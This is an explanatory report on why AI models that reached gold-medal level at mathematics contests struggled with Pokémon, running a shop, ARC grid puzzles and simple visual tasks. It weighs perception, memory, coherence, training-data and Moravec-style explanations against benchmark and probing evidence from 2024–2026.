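# Why AI models that win mathematics medals failed at simple games, shop-keeping and visual puzzles

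## The contrast and four possible explanations

In 2025, the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) models varied oddly from task to task. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for pre-university mathematicians. That same year, Claude got stuck in *Pokémon Red*, a video game that children have been finishing since the 1990s, and lost money running a snack shop in the San Francisco office of its maker, Anthropic. AI systems also did badly on colored-grid puzzles that ordinary people can solve. According to IntuitionLabs, no system on the public leaderboard scored above 5 percent in early 2025. Researchers call this an uneven, or "jagged", capability profile.

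AI models have since succeeded at most of the games and puzzles they once failed. Claude finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8 percent on the grid puzzles, according to the *Results* table of ARC Prize, the foundation that sets them. It also scored 100 percent on a newer set of puzzle games. Chollet (2026) reported that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date) had scored below 1 percent on those games in March. But the real businesses that AI models ran were still losing money late in 2026.

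In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the contest's 4.5-hour limit, earning a gold-medal score of 35 points out of 42. The contest's coordinators graded its proofs by the criteria they use for students, about 8 percent of whom win gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the team trained this version further on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions and added tips on Olympiad problems to its instructions. Willison (2025), in a blog entry of the same title, noted that OpenAI's model earned the same score and missed the same problem. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, announced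 that Gemini reached gold-medal level again in September, this time at the world finals of the main university programming contest. The system that won medals and the one that ran the shop were different systems from different companies, and that alone may explain part of the contrast.

### Model, agent, harness and context window

A model is a large network of numbers that turns an input, such as the text of an Olympiad problem, into an output, such as a proof. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so a user can give the model a screenshot with a question about it.

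An agent is a model run in a loop, so that it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Anthropic's shopkeeper was an agent. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, the model used its web search tool and quickly found two suppliers.

The harness, often called a scaffold, is the software around the model. It controls what the model sees, which tools it has and what it keeps between steps. David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who created the Claude Pokémon stream, published a simple one. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, by qingze, quotes its documentation, which describes a loop. The program takes a screenshot from the emulator (software that runs the old game on a modern computer), reads some facts about the state of play from the game's memory, and sends both to Claude. Claude answers with a button to press, and the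 loop starts over.

A context window is the most text and images a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Among the models in *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovery in games, windows range from about 262,000 to 1 million tokens. The size can depend on who hosts the model. GPT-5.5 has a window of 1 million tokens, but Amazon's hosting service offered it with 272,000, so the harness had to cut the oldest steps in very long games.

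The model keeps nothing between calls. Training fixes the numbers inside it and ordinary use does not change them, so every call starts from the same state. When the model appears to remember something, the harness, or the provider's service acting for the harness, has put that information back into the input.

Suppose an agent learns at step 40 that a red key opens the cellar, and reaches the cellar at step 900. If the harness passes on only the latest 500 steps, the agent no longer has that fact unless it wrote it in a note that the harness still supplies. The shopkeeper kept such notes on balances and cash flow because, as Anthropic explained, the shop's full history would have overwhelmed the context window. Another remedy is compaction, replacing the older part of a long record with a shorter version so that the run can continue. Both remedies require choosing what to keep, and a bad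 choice affects the agent for the rest of the run.

### Four explanations and their predictions

A model is given an Olympiad problem all at once, as a short text. The problem doesn't change while the model works on it, and the model finishes within hours. In a video game, the model is given a stream of pictures, each move changes the scene, and the run can last for weeks. Three of the four explanations each start from one of these differences, while according to the fourth, the differences are irrelevant.

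The first and simplest explanation is perception, meaning that the model may misread what is in front of it. The engineers cited in Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* said that Claude handled Pokémon's text and battles well but struggled to process the screen. If perception is at fault, supplying the scene as text should fix the failure. For example, a model told that there is a wall to the north should stop walking into it. This test is slightly imperfect, because a model that receives a grid as rows of digits must still assemble a two-dimensional scene from them, and it could be bad at that too.

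The memory explanation is that the model reads the scene correctly but then loses what it has learned. If so, preserving the record should fix the failure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test close to this one, using ARC Prize's set of puzzle games without instructions. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, on a scale that compares a player's moves with a human baseline. The model received each frame as text, so vision cannot explain the gain. The new score was still below the 48 percent that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. Memory was evidently a large part of that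 model's problem, but probably not all of it.

Long-horizon coherence means keeping to consistent goals, facts and plans over hundreds or thousands of steps. An agent can lose coherence even when it has a complete record of the run. If loss of coherence explains the failures, they should increase as runs get longer, even when nothing is missing from the record.

Longer runs would fail more often even if the agent never drifted, because each step adds another chance of a fatal mistake. An agent that makes such a mistake on one step in a thousand gets through 100 steps about 90 percent of the time (0.999 to the power of 100), but through 1,000 steps only about 37 percent of the time. A falling success rate on longer tasks is therefore weak evidence of drift. A rising rate of mistakes per step would be better evidence, with step 5,000 going wrong more often than an equally hard step 50.

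The early evidence on coherence is mixed. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model that finished *Pokémon Blue*, credits the agent with "remarkable long-term task coherence", enough to carry it to the end of the game. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for frontier models playing *Pokémon Emerald* in general coding harnesses such as Claude Code. The agents made false assumptions about their progress and lost their place in the sequence of objectives. Yet the same models completed the test route, which ends at the game's first major opponent, in a harness built for the game. If coherence depends on the harness, it is hard to treat as a fixed property of the model.

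The last possible explanation is that the models lack general ability, meaning competence that carries over to tasks they were not specifically trained for. ARC Prize, which builds its tests around this idea, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If models lack this ability, they win medals in subjects that their training covers densely and start to fail where it covers less. ARC Prize (2025) similarly argued that the reasoning of current models depended on their knowledge of a field in a way that human reasoning does not. In that case, aids to sight or memory should not be enough to prevent the failures, and models should fail again at each new kind of task. The same article quotes François Chollet, who created the puzzles, as saying that AGI will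 have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI.

In March 2026 this prediction seemed to come true. The foundation released ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100 percent for humans and 0.26 percent for frontier AI, although models were already making progress on the foundation's older grid puzzles. But besides being new, the games require a player to explore and to carry lessons from one level to the next, whereas an old puzzle shows everything at once. A model with a poor record of its own past would therefore also have failed the games. OpenAI's experiment suggests that this partly explains the low scores.

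A high score doesn't settle the question either. When GPT-6 Astra almost cleared ARC-AGI-3 in September, ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI because the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and the real world does not. That is a fair point about the test, but it also makes a lack of general ability the hardest of the four explanations to refute, since anyone defending that explanation can respond to each success by asking for another kind of task.

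### Two rivals: missing tools and too much helpfulness

Anthropic offered two further explanations for the shop's losses, and neither requires a deep fault in the model. One is that the model lacked careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools, such as customer-tracking software, which Anthropic thought very likely caused many of the mistakes. A human manager without a ledger would also do badly. If this explanation is right, the same model should do better with better prompts and tools.

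Equipment clearly matters at the extreme. Karten and colleagues found that frontier models with no harness made effectively no progress in *Pokémon Emerald*. They wandered, repeated failed actions and got caught in loops of dialogue. But "tools" overlaps with other explanations. A notebook is also a memory aid, and a program that describes the screen in words is also an aid to perception. To count as a separate explanation, missing tools should mean things like the customer software, which would still be useful to an agent with perfect sight and memory.

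The other rival explanation is that training makes models too accommodating. Companies train chatbots to be helpful, and Anthropic speculated that this had made the shopkeeper far too willing to grant requests, including requests for discounts. If this explanation is right, the failure should appear only when somebody is asking the model for something, so it could explain many of the failures in a shop but almost none in a grid puzzle. Firmer instructions or different training should also reduce the failure, even if what the model sees and remembers stays the same.

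### Why one failure can fit several explanations

Claude's trouble in Mt. Moon, an early cave in *Pokémon Red*, shows how hard it is to infer a cause from an incident. In one run, Claude took 78 hours to get out of the cave, according to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, while an average person finishes the whole game in about 26. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes another attempt, in which Claude deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, which sends the player back to a nearby Pokémon Center. It then deleted its notes on the cave because it wrongly assumed it had made it through.

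The deletion looks like a memory failure. It could also be a failure of perception, since the notes were intact until Claude misjudged where it was, or equally one of coherence, since Claude had itself chosen to faint as a way out and then treated the result as having crossed the cave. Someone who suspects a lack of general ability will point out that a child would have noticed. People who followed the Claude runs also disagreed about the cause. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* attributed the trouble to poor memory and weak executive function (the management of one's own plans), while a commenter on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon*, writing about a later model, thought vision was surely one of the big factors.

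A failure that looks purely visual may have another cause. Claude Opus 4.6 got stuck for months at puzzles that required pushing a boulder onto a switch. The main text of *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* says that the model could not see the switch. A commenter on the same page, who had watched the run, disagreed, saying that the model often noticed the odd-looking tile but dismissed it as an item or floor decoration.

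The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were also explained in two ways. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and traced the scores to three recurring reasoning errors, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported. OpenAI reviewed attempts by the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, saw similarly poor play, and traced much of it to the harness. The two findings are compatible, because a model will probably reason badly about a game if the harness makes it work out the game anew at every move.

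Telling the explanations apart requires a comparison in which only one thing changes. Claude's eventual win at *Pokémon Red* did not provide one. The winning run had a new model, Opus 4.7, but also new tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, and permission to queue longer sequences of button presses. Nobody had rerun the older models in the new harness. The model itself had also improved in several ways, and *On getting unstuck* lists memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision. Any of these changes might explain the win.

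Karten and colleagues make the same complaint about the 2025 Pokémon demonstrations as a whole, which used different games, harnesses and measures of success. They propose treating harness and model as separate variables, and describing each system by its representation of the game state, its tools, its memory, its feedback and any extra training. Researchers can then hold the model fixed and swap the harness, or the reverse. OpenAI's experiment held the model fixed, so it is more informative than a year of watching Claude play. But OpenAI changed two settings, retained reasoning and compaction, and reported the final gain for both together. The headline figures therefore show that the record mattered, but not how much each setting contributed.

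Aids can mislead in two further ways. First, a model may ignore the aid. *Research Notes*, which ran three models on *Pokémon Red*, switched on a navigation tool and found that Claude "pretty much never used it". So even if an aid changes nothing, the weakness it was meant to fix may still be causing the failure. Second, the aid may do the task for the model. If a pathfinding program computes the way out of a maze, the agent's escape reveals little about whether the model had been failing to see the walls, forgetting its route or planning badly.

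## Theories of why easy tasks can be hard for machines

Robotics researchers encountered a similar contrast decades before ChatGPT. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to make them see and move around as well as a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* reprints the passage.

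*Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) shows how wide the gap was. An average computer of the day could add a million large numbers in a second, but the Stanford Cart, a mobile robot with a television camera, needed about 15 minutes of computing before each one-meter move. It took about five hours to cross a large room.

### An argument from evolution

Moravec (1991) argues in *The Universal Robot* that evolution has had much longer to improve seeing and moving than abstract reasoning. For hundreds of millions of years, animals' survival has depended on seeing and moving well, so evolution has organized large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. He estimates that abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, which is too little time for the brain to have become good at it.

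People misjudge how hard seeing and chess are because they go by how much effort they feel. Seeing happens unconsciously, and humans and most animals can do it, so people don't think of it as an achievement. Chess looks harder because it takes conscious effort and few people play it well. In Moravec's view, the feeling of effort reflects how well evolution has fitted the brain to a task rather than how much computation the task requires.

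The last step of the argument extends it from brains to machines. An engineer has to supply all the computation that evolution built into the brain. If reasoning needs little computation and seeing needs a great deal, machines should catch up with people at reasoning first. This assumes that tasks are hard to engineer because of the amount of computation they need. A task could also be hard because nobody knows how to write the program or, today, because there is little data to train a model on.

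Moravec backed the argument with estimates in a 1984 essay. A hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rewired as an adding circuit, could sum a thousand numbers a second, and a whole brain rewired that way would be 100,000 times as fast as a computer of the time. By these estimates, people are slow at arithmetic because their brains are wired badly for it. In vision, the brain does the equivalent of 10,000 basic retinal operations a second, while a typical computer took two minutes to do one. The essay concludes that computer vision was 100,000 times too slow, but it converts 10,000 operations a second to 3 million an hour instead of 36 million. With that corrected, computer vision was more than a million times too slow.

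Moravec thought machine perception was held back largely by a shortage of computing power, and that this would pass. In his 1984 essay, he expected machines to have fair perceptual and motor competence in less than a decade and to be equivalent to humans in about twenty years. In his 1991 essay, he expected robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010. Both forecasts were far too early. That counts against the idea that computing power was the main thing missing, but not against his prediction that reasoning would come before perception.

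### Did anyone check?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested whether tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for AI. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. Narayanan thinks that AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. They are interested in tasks that are easy for only one, such as soccer, which people can play and robots can't, or web search, where machines are far better than people.

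Researchers' choice of tasks can create an inverse relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines. Suppose 25 of 100 tasks are easy for both, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people, and 25 are easy only for machines. Across all 100, difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for machines. If researchers drop the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the remaining 50 show a perfect inverse relationship.

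Several papers from 2026 report tests close to the one Narayanan describes, and their results only partly support the paradox. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gave five models long computer tasks and measured human difficulty by the time a person would need. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3 percent were hard for the models, compared with 44.4 percent of those that would take less than half an hour. This is the opposite of what the paradox suggests. But only 11.1 percent of the short tasks were easy for the models, which the paper attributes to the demands of perceiving and interacting with the screen. That figure could also mean that nearly all the tasks were difficult for the models.

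*CogToM* (2026), a test of how well language models work out what other people perceive, think and feel, found a similar mixture. On most kinds of question, the models were right about as often as two human experts agreed on the answer. The biggest exception was questions about perception, where the experts always agreed and the models scored below 30 percent. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 language models did tasks that economists use in experiments to make people work. They averaged 100 percent on addition but were weak at visual searches, such as counting zeros, and at Sudoku, which isn't easy for people either.

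The choice of tasks can reverse the result. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people and models on 100 puzzles, measuring difficulty by response time for people and by the amount of written reasoning for models. Within a family of puzzles, such as mazes, people and models tended to find the same ones harder. Across all the puzzles, however, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, mainly because of two families. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. A different selection of families might well have given a positive relationship overall, which is Narayanan's point. Still, the contrast between arithmetic and mazes is real, and it matches what Moravec predicted.

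A defender of the paradox can therefore give up the general rule and still make the narrower claim that, among tasks people find easy, machines have the most trouble with those that depend on perception or movement. This is consistent with Moravec's 1991 essay. He claimed that computers matched people only in "very narrow areas of rational thought", such as chess and proving theorems, and he grouped common sense with perception among the things computers did a million times worse.

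This also partly answers Narayanan's objection that reasoning can't be easy, because reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which is supposed to be hard. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, a planner from around 1970 that arranged a robot's basic actions into sequences, using the listed preconditions and consequences of each. Such programs work only in closed worlds with fixed rules, and Moravec would have agreed that reasoning outside them needs common sense. But *Mind Children* also says that reasoning works only because much older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. If so, it's odd to expect machines to master reasoning first. Narayanan suspects that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning to master.

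They also read the history of computer vision differently. Narayanan notes that machine vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when programs suddenly became much better at recognizing objects. Most of the ideas behind those programs dated from the 1980s, so the paradox had not helped predict the improvement. Yet Narayanan attributes the delay to the method's need for graphics chips, which researchers had only then begun to use for AI. That is close to Moravec's argument that computers were not powerful enough to see.

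The evolutionary argument is hard to test directly because nobody can rerun evolution. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), a study of which jobs AI might take over, suggests an indirect test. People should all be about equally good at skills that evolution has had a long time to perfect, as they are at seeing, but should differ widely at newer skills such as algebra. AI should then do worst at the tasks where people differ least. If a broad sample of tasks showed no such pattern, the evolutionary explanation would be much less convincing, even if machines still had trouble with perception.

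### A robot dog and a beach ball

The paradox should be easiest to see in physical tasks. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes two rounds of an experiment at Anthropic with an off-the-shelf four-legged robot. In August 2025, two teams of employees who were not robotics experts took part, one with Claude's help and one without. They had to connect to the robot's camera and laser distance sensor, write a program to drive it, track its path, detect a beach ball and, finally, make the robot fetch the ball on its own.

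The experimenters had tested beforehand whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do all this without people, but it got stuck connecting to the robot, as the team without Claude later did. This failure doesn't fit Moravec's argument well, because people also found the task hard. Connecting a computer to a sensor requires working with software and manuals, which evolution didn't prepare people to do.

By June 2026 that obstacle had gone. Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved its commands. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics.

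Opus 4.7 didn't manage to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and line it up, but it couldn't control its pushes well enough to bring the ball back. People using the manufacturer's controller had managed this after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting the next push. At first sight, this is what Moravec predicted, because the model failed at pushing a ball across a floor after doing in minutes the programming that had taken people hours.

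But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the people who succeeded steered by hand, while Claude had to write a program to steer. The employees who managed to write such a program also failed. A researcher with more robotics experience did succeed, and Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current models could too, given more time and a better harness. The experiment also left out low-level control of the robot's movements, which should be the hardest part if Moravec is right. A better test would give a person and a model the same camera picture and the same controls. If the model then steered the ball back as easily as it had connected the camera, that would be evidence against the narrower version of the paradox too.

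### Plentiful data and automatic marking

Another kind of theory tries to explain the jagged profile by how companies train their models. The phrase comes largely from a 2023 study of office work, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. In their experiment, consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did better on a range of tasks than those who worked without it. But they were right less often on one problem, which the researchers had picked because it lay beyond the model's abilities. Since the tasks seemed about equally difficult to people, the researchers pictured the limit of AI's abilities as a jagged line.

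The usual explanation for this unevenness is that models are strongest where training data are plentiful and a program can check the answers. Developers first train a model to predict text, so it learns most about what people have written about most. Then they have it attempt problems many times. A program marks each attempt, and the training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely in future. This can go on for millions of rounds without a human marker if the problems are mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The Gemini system that won an Olympiad medal had related extra training on theorem-proving data.

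Narayanan suggests that the lack of such a marker limits AI in fields like law. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which it has won, but nobody can tell a model immediately and reliably which of a million legal arguments are good. On this account, how hard a task is for AI depends on whether a machine can mark the results or a human has to judge them, not on how long ago people's ancestors acquired the skill.

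Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on tasks without them. They argue that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use the first kind, on which progress has been rapid. In their own evaluation, frontier agents did open-ended research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This is good evidence of a gap in 2026, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Showing growth would require running the same test at several dates, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly with newer models. Even repeated tests may miss some progress, because progress is hard to measure where answers are hard to check.

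A more awkward problem for the theory is that many of these failures happened on tasks that a machine can mark. A program can tell whether a player has finished *Pokémon Red*, a grid puzzle has a correct answer, and even a shop has a bank balance. To explain these failures, the theory also has to cover how soon feedback arrives and how clearly it shows which actions helped. A shop's bank balance takes weeks to show whether a decision was good, and it depends on much besides that decision. Finishing a long video game is a clear success, but it comes after many thousands of button presses and doesn't indicate which of them helped.

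The data half of the theory needs a similar refinement. The web has plenty of advice on how to play *Pokémon Red*, so a model can learn from text which attack works on which opponent. It has far less material that pairs a picture of the screen with the right button to press. This would explain why Claude did well in battles and badly at finding its way. But a theory that can be refined like this after the results are known can explain almost anything. If a model succeeds, somebody can say that the task must have been in its training data, and outsiders can rarely check because companies publish little about that data.

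The theory is testable only if it makes predictions in advance. It would count against the theory if a model kept failing at a task after heavy training on it with quick, automatic marking, or if models improved rapidly at a task with scarce data and no reliable marker. Project Fetch doesn't clearly count against it, even though Anthropic hadn't trained Claude specially for robotics, because the parts Claude did well were mostly programming, where examples are plentiful and a model can quickly find out whether something works.

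### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet's theory starts from what the word "intelligence" should mean. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Three quantities matter besides the skill itself. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts to learn. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the situations it must handle differ from those it has practiced on. Leaving out some weights and averages, the formula comes to this:

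intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of: generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two players reach the same skill level at a new game. Both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but the first needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 990. By the formula, the first is 50 times as intelligent, because its knowledge and experience total 20 units and the second's total 1,000.

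On this view, a gold medal is evidence of skill but not of how much practice the skill took. A student who wins one has worked through several thousand problems at most, while a model has trained on a large part of everything people have written about mathematics. Chollet argues that anyone with enough data can train a system to a high level of skill at a chosen task, and that this skill is little evidence of how the system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. Olympiad problems are new each year, so solving them still takes some generalization, but nobody can work out how much without knowing what was in the training data.

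Chollet's theory is also connected to Moravec's through the bottom half of the fraction. If a billion years of evolution have built knowledge of space and objects into the human brain, that knowledge belongs among a person's priors. Someone who solves a visual puzzle at a glance may be using it and learning very little. Chollet saw this problem, so ARC-AGI, the series of tests built on his definition, is meant to rely only on basic knowledge that all people share, such as the ideas of objects, counting and simple geometry. This makes comparisons between people fair, but comparisons with a model are less clearly fair, because the model may fail because it lacks those basic ideas, not because it learns slowly.

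Some people may find the definition unhelpful, since someone who wants a theorem proved has little reason to care how much practice the prover needed. Unlike the definition, the accompanying claim that medal-winning models learn new things inefficiently could be false. It would be disproved if these models mastered unfamiliar tasks in as few attempts as people do, and kept doing so when the kind of task changed.

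### Where the theories agree too easily

All three theories would have predicted Claude's trouble with *Pokémon Red* in 2025, so that trouble doesn't show which is right. The game depends on reading pictures, gives little useful feedback along the way, and keeps putting the player in unfamiliar places. The theories differ more in the remedies they suggest. Moravec's suggests more computing power for perception, the second suggests training on similar games with frequent feedback, and Chollet's suggests better ways of learning from few examples. But several things usually improve at once, as they did before Claude eventually won the game, so even a success may not show which theory is right.

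A theory about kinds of task also cannot identify what went wrong in a particular run. In his 1984 essay, Moravec imagines a program that sends Uranus, one of the laboratory's robots, down a corridor to the third door to fetch a cup. The second door has posters on it and the light is poor, so the door detector misses it and the count is one short. The robot passes the correct door and goes through the next one, which leads to a staircase. Someone watching might say that the robot had miscounted or forgotten what it was doing. To find the real cause, they would need a record of the detector's output at each door, or a second run with the lights on.

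## Controlled tests of vision on simple images and game screens

Researchers have examined the numbers inside small vision-language models to see whether they contained details that the models missed in their answers. They have also given models the same game as a picture and as text.

### From pixels to words

Software first cuts the picture into small patches. A vision encoder, a network trained on huge numbers of pictures, turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that describes the patch and some of its surroundings. A smaller network, the projection, converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the form the language model uses for words. The language model passes these tokens and the words of the question through a stack of layers and writes its answer one token at a time.

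In most current models, the visual tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The visual tokens therefore carry only information from the picture, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused*. A person asked whether two circles touch will look at the gap between them. The encoder processes the picture the same way whatever the question is, so it gives the gap no more attention than the empty corners.

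Models may misread small symbols because each token covers a large area of the picture. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested several models, including GPT-4o, which used 85 tokens for a whole picture at low resolution. At high resolution, it added 170 tokens for every tile of 512 by 512 pixels. Each of those added tokens covers about 1,500 pixels, equivalent to a square 39 pixels wide, so a gap of one or two pixels changes very little of the square.

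Exact positions can also be lost because encoders learn mostly from natural photographs, often paired with captions, and captions rarely give the exact place and size of a shape. Counts can go wrong even if the encoder represents every patch well, because no single patch contains the count. The language model has to count objects across many tokens without missing one or counting one twice.

### Circles, logos and tangled lines

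Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues gave four commercial models seven tasks with simple shapes. The models averaged 58 percent, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78 percent. The researchers expected humans to score 100 percent but didn't test any people. On 1,800 pictures of two bent lines that cross zero, one or two times, the models counted the crossings correctly 57 percent of the time; guessing would give 33 percent. On 240 pictures of overlapping circles, they averaged 39 percent.

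All four models counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83 percent of the time, but with six circles, the accuracy of three of them fell almost to zero. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five circles, 99.7 percent of its answers were "5". The researchers think the models were biased toward the Olympic logo, which has five overlapping rings. When they moved the circles apart, both Claude models counted at least 96 percent correctly. "Blind" is therefore too strong a word for these models, which could see and count shapes that didn't touch.

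In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tried to produce this kind of interference by altering familiar pictures, such as giving a bird a third leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They then asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, made no mistakes on 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they averaged 17 percent accuracy, and only 1 percent on three-legged birds. About 76 percent of their answers matched what the researchers had predicted from common knowledge, such as two legs for a bird. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 points, while adding the subject's name to the picture lowered it by 2 to 6 points. Both results suggest that recognizing the subject contributed to the models' errors.

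More recent models still had trouble with simple pictures at the start of 2026. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 picture questions based on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7 percent, GPT-5.2 34.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2 percent. The models did worst at counting the blocks in a drawing of a stack where some blocks were hidden. The adults made no mistakes on this task, while the best model scored 20.5 percent.

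Chen and colleagues also report that Gemini scored about 20 points below six-year-olds and that most models did worse than three-year-olds. This comparison is much less reliable than the one with adults. It used only 20 questions, so a 20-point gap is four questions, and all the children came from a single school population.

One question shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each at the start of a winding line. The lines cross and end at a blue, a yellow and a green trash bin, and the player has to match each object to its bin. The cup's line leads to blue, the newspaper's to yellow and the apple core's to green. Gemini 3 Pro started at the cup and went left, down the outer edge, along the bottom and up to the green bin. It then went from the apple core left along the top, down the second vertical line and into the blue bin. It matched the newspaper to the yellow bin by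 elimination, so that correct answer is no evidence of good tracing.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model switched lines at a crossing. They attribute the error to having to describe a continuous curve in words, which made the model lose track of which curve it was following. That is plausible, but the model's written reasoning can't establish it. The encoder might have blurred the crossing, or the language model might have received a clear representation of it and still followed the wrong branch. The researchers also had three image generators draw the routes instead of describing them, and none solved any of the maze or line-tracing questions. These were different models, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result doesn't support the idea that words were the main obstacle.

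Models have also struggled to read analog clocks. Stanford HAI's *technical performance* reports that the best score on ClockBench, which tests this skill, was 50.6 percent, by GPT-5.4, compared with about 90 percent for people. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, so this score and those on BabyVision come from models older than the best ones of December 2026.

### Missing, unused or overruled

A model can get a picture wrong because its encoder missed a detail, because the language model received the detail but didn't use it, or because prior knowledge outweighed it. In the last case, the model might have evidence that a bird in the picture has three legs and still answer two, because birds normally have two. The wrong answer looks the same in every case, but a better encoder would help only if the encoder had missed the detail.

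Researchers look for the detail with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the right answer from a model's internal vectors. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes on the vectors that two small open models produced from thousands of pictures of line crossings and paired circles. The probes were right more than 99 percent of the time, whether the vectors came from before or after the projection. The complete models scored 33 and 38 percent on the crossings, little or no better than guessing, and 73 and 84 percent on the circles. So the detail had reached the language model, at least in these two tasks.

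This doesn't mean the language model could easily have used it. Each probe was trained on thousands of examples of a single question, and the model was not. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work showing that probes can overstate how much a model relies on the image. Conversely, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which probed 14 encoders, cautions that a probe scoring no better than chance doesn't prove the information is absent.

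Veikherman and colleagues tried to allow for a probe's mistakes. They asked two open models of about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, about the color, material or shape of objects in some 6,000 photographs. Their probe passes the visual tokens covering the object through the part of the language model that normally chooses the next word, which ranks the vocabulary. If the object is a yellow car, "yellow" should rank above "red" and "blue". A similar check tests for evidence of the car itself. The probe found evidence of both the object and the attribute in 84 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70 percent of Qwen's.

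To get a cautious lower bound, they made the object harder to see, for example by blurring it, and recorded how often the probe then found nothing. In outline:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (probe's failure rate on the original pictures ÷ its failure rate on the degraded ones)

For example, the probe might find nothing in 15 of 100 errors, and in 60 of 100 once the object is blurred. The method assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when evidence is truly missing as when the object is blurred. At most 25 of the errors can then lack evidence, because 60 percent of 25 is 15. In the other 75 or more, the model had evidence that it didn't use. From the real figures, the method gave lower bounds of 77.5 percent of errors for LLaVA and 61 percent for Qwen.

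They also increased the model's attention to the object's part of the picture, which corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it hadn't. This supports the idea that the probe was detecting something the model could use. But the color of a car is a much coarser detail than a gap between two circles, and both models are small. Outside researchers can rarely probe the commercial models that played the games, because the companies don't release the models' internal numbers.

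Other probing studies suggest the same. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's answers with probes at the encoder, the projection and the language model's output, which can show where information becomes hard to recover. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested whether models can judge the slant of a surface from its texture. Its probes of four vision encoders suggest that the problem starts where the language model receives the encoder's output.

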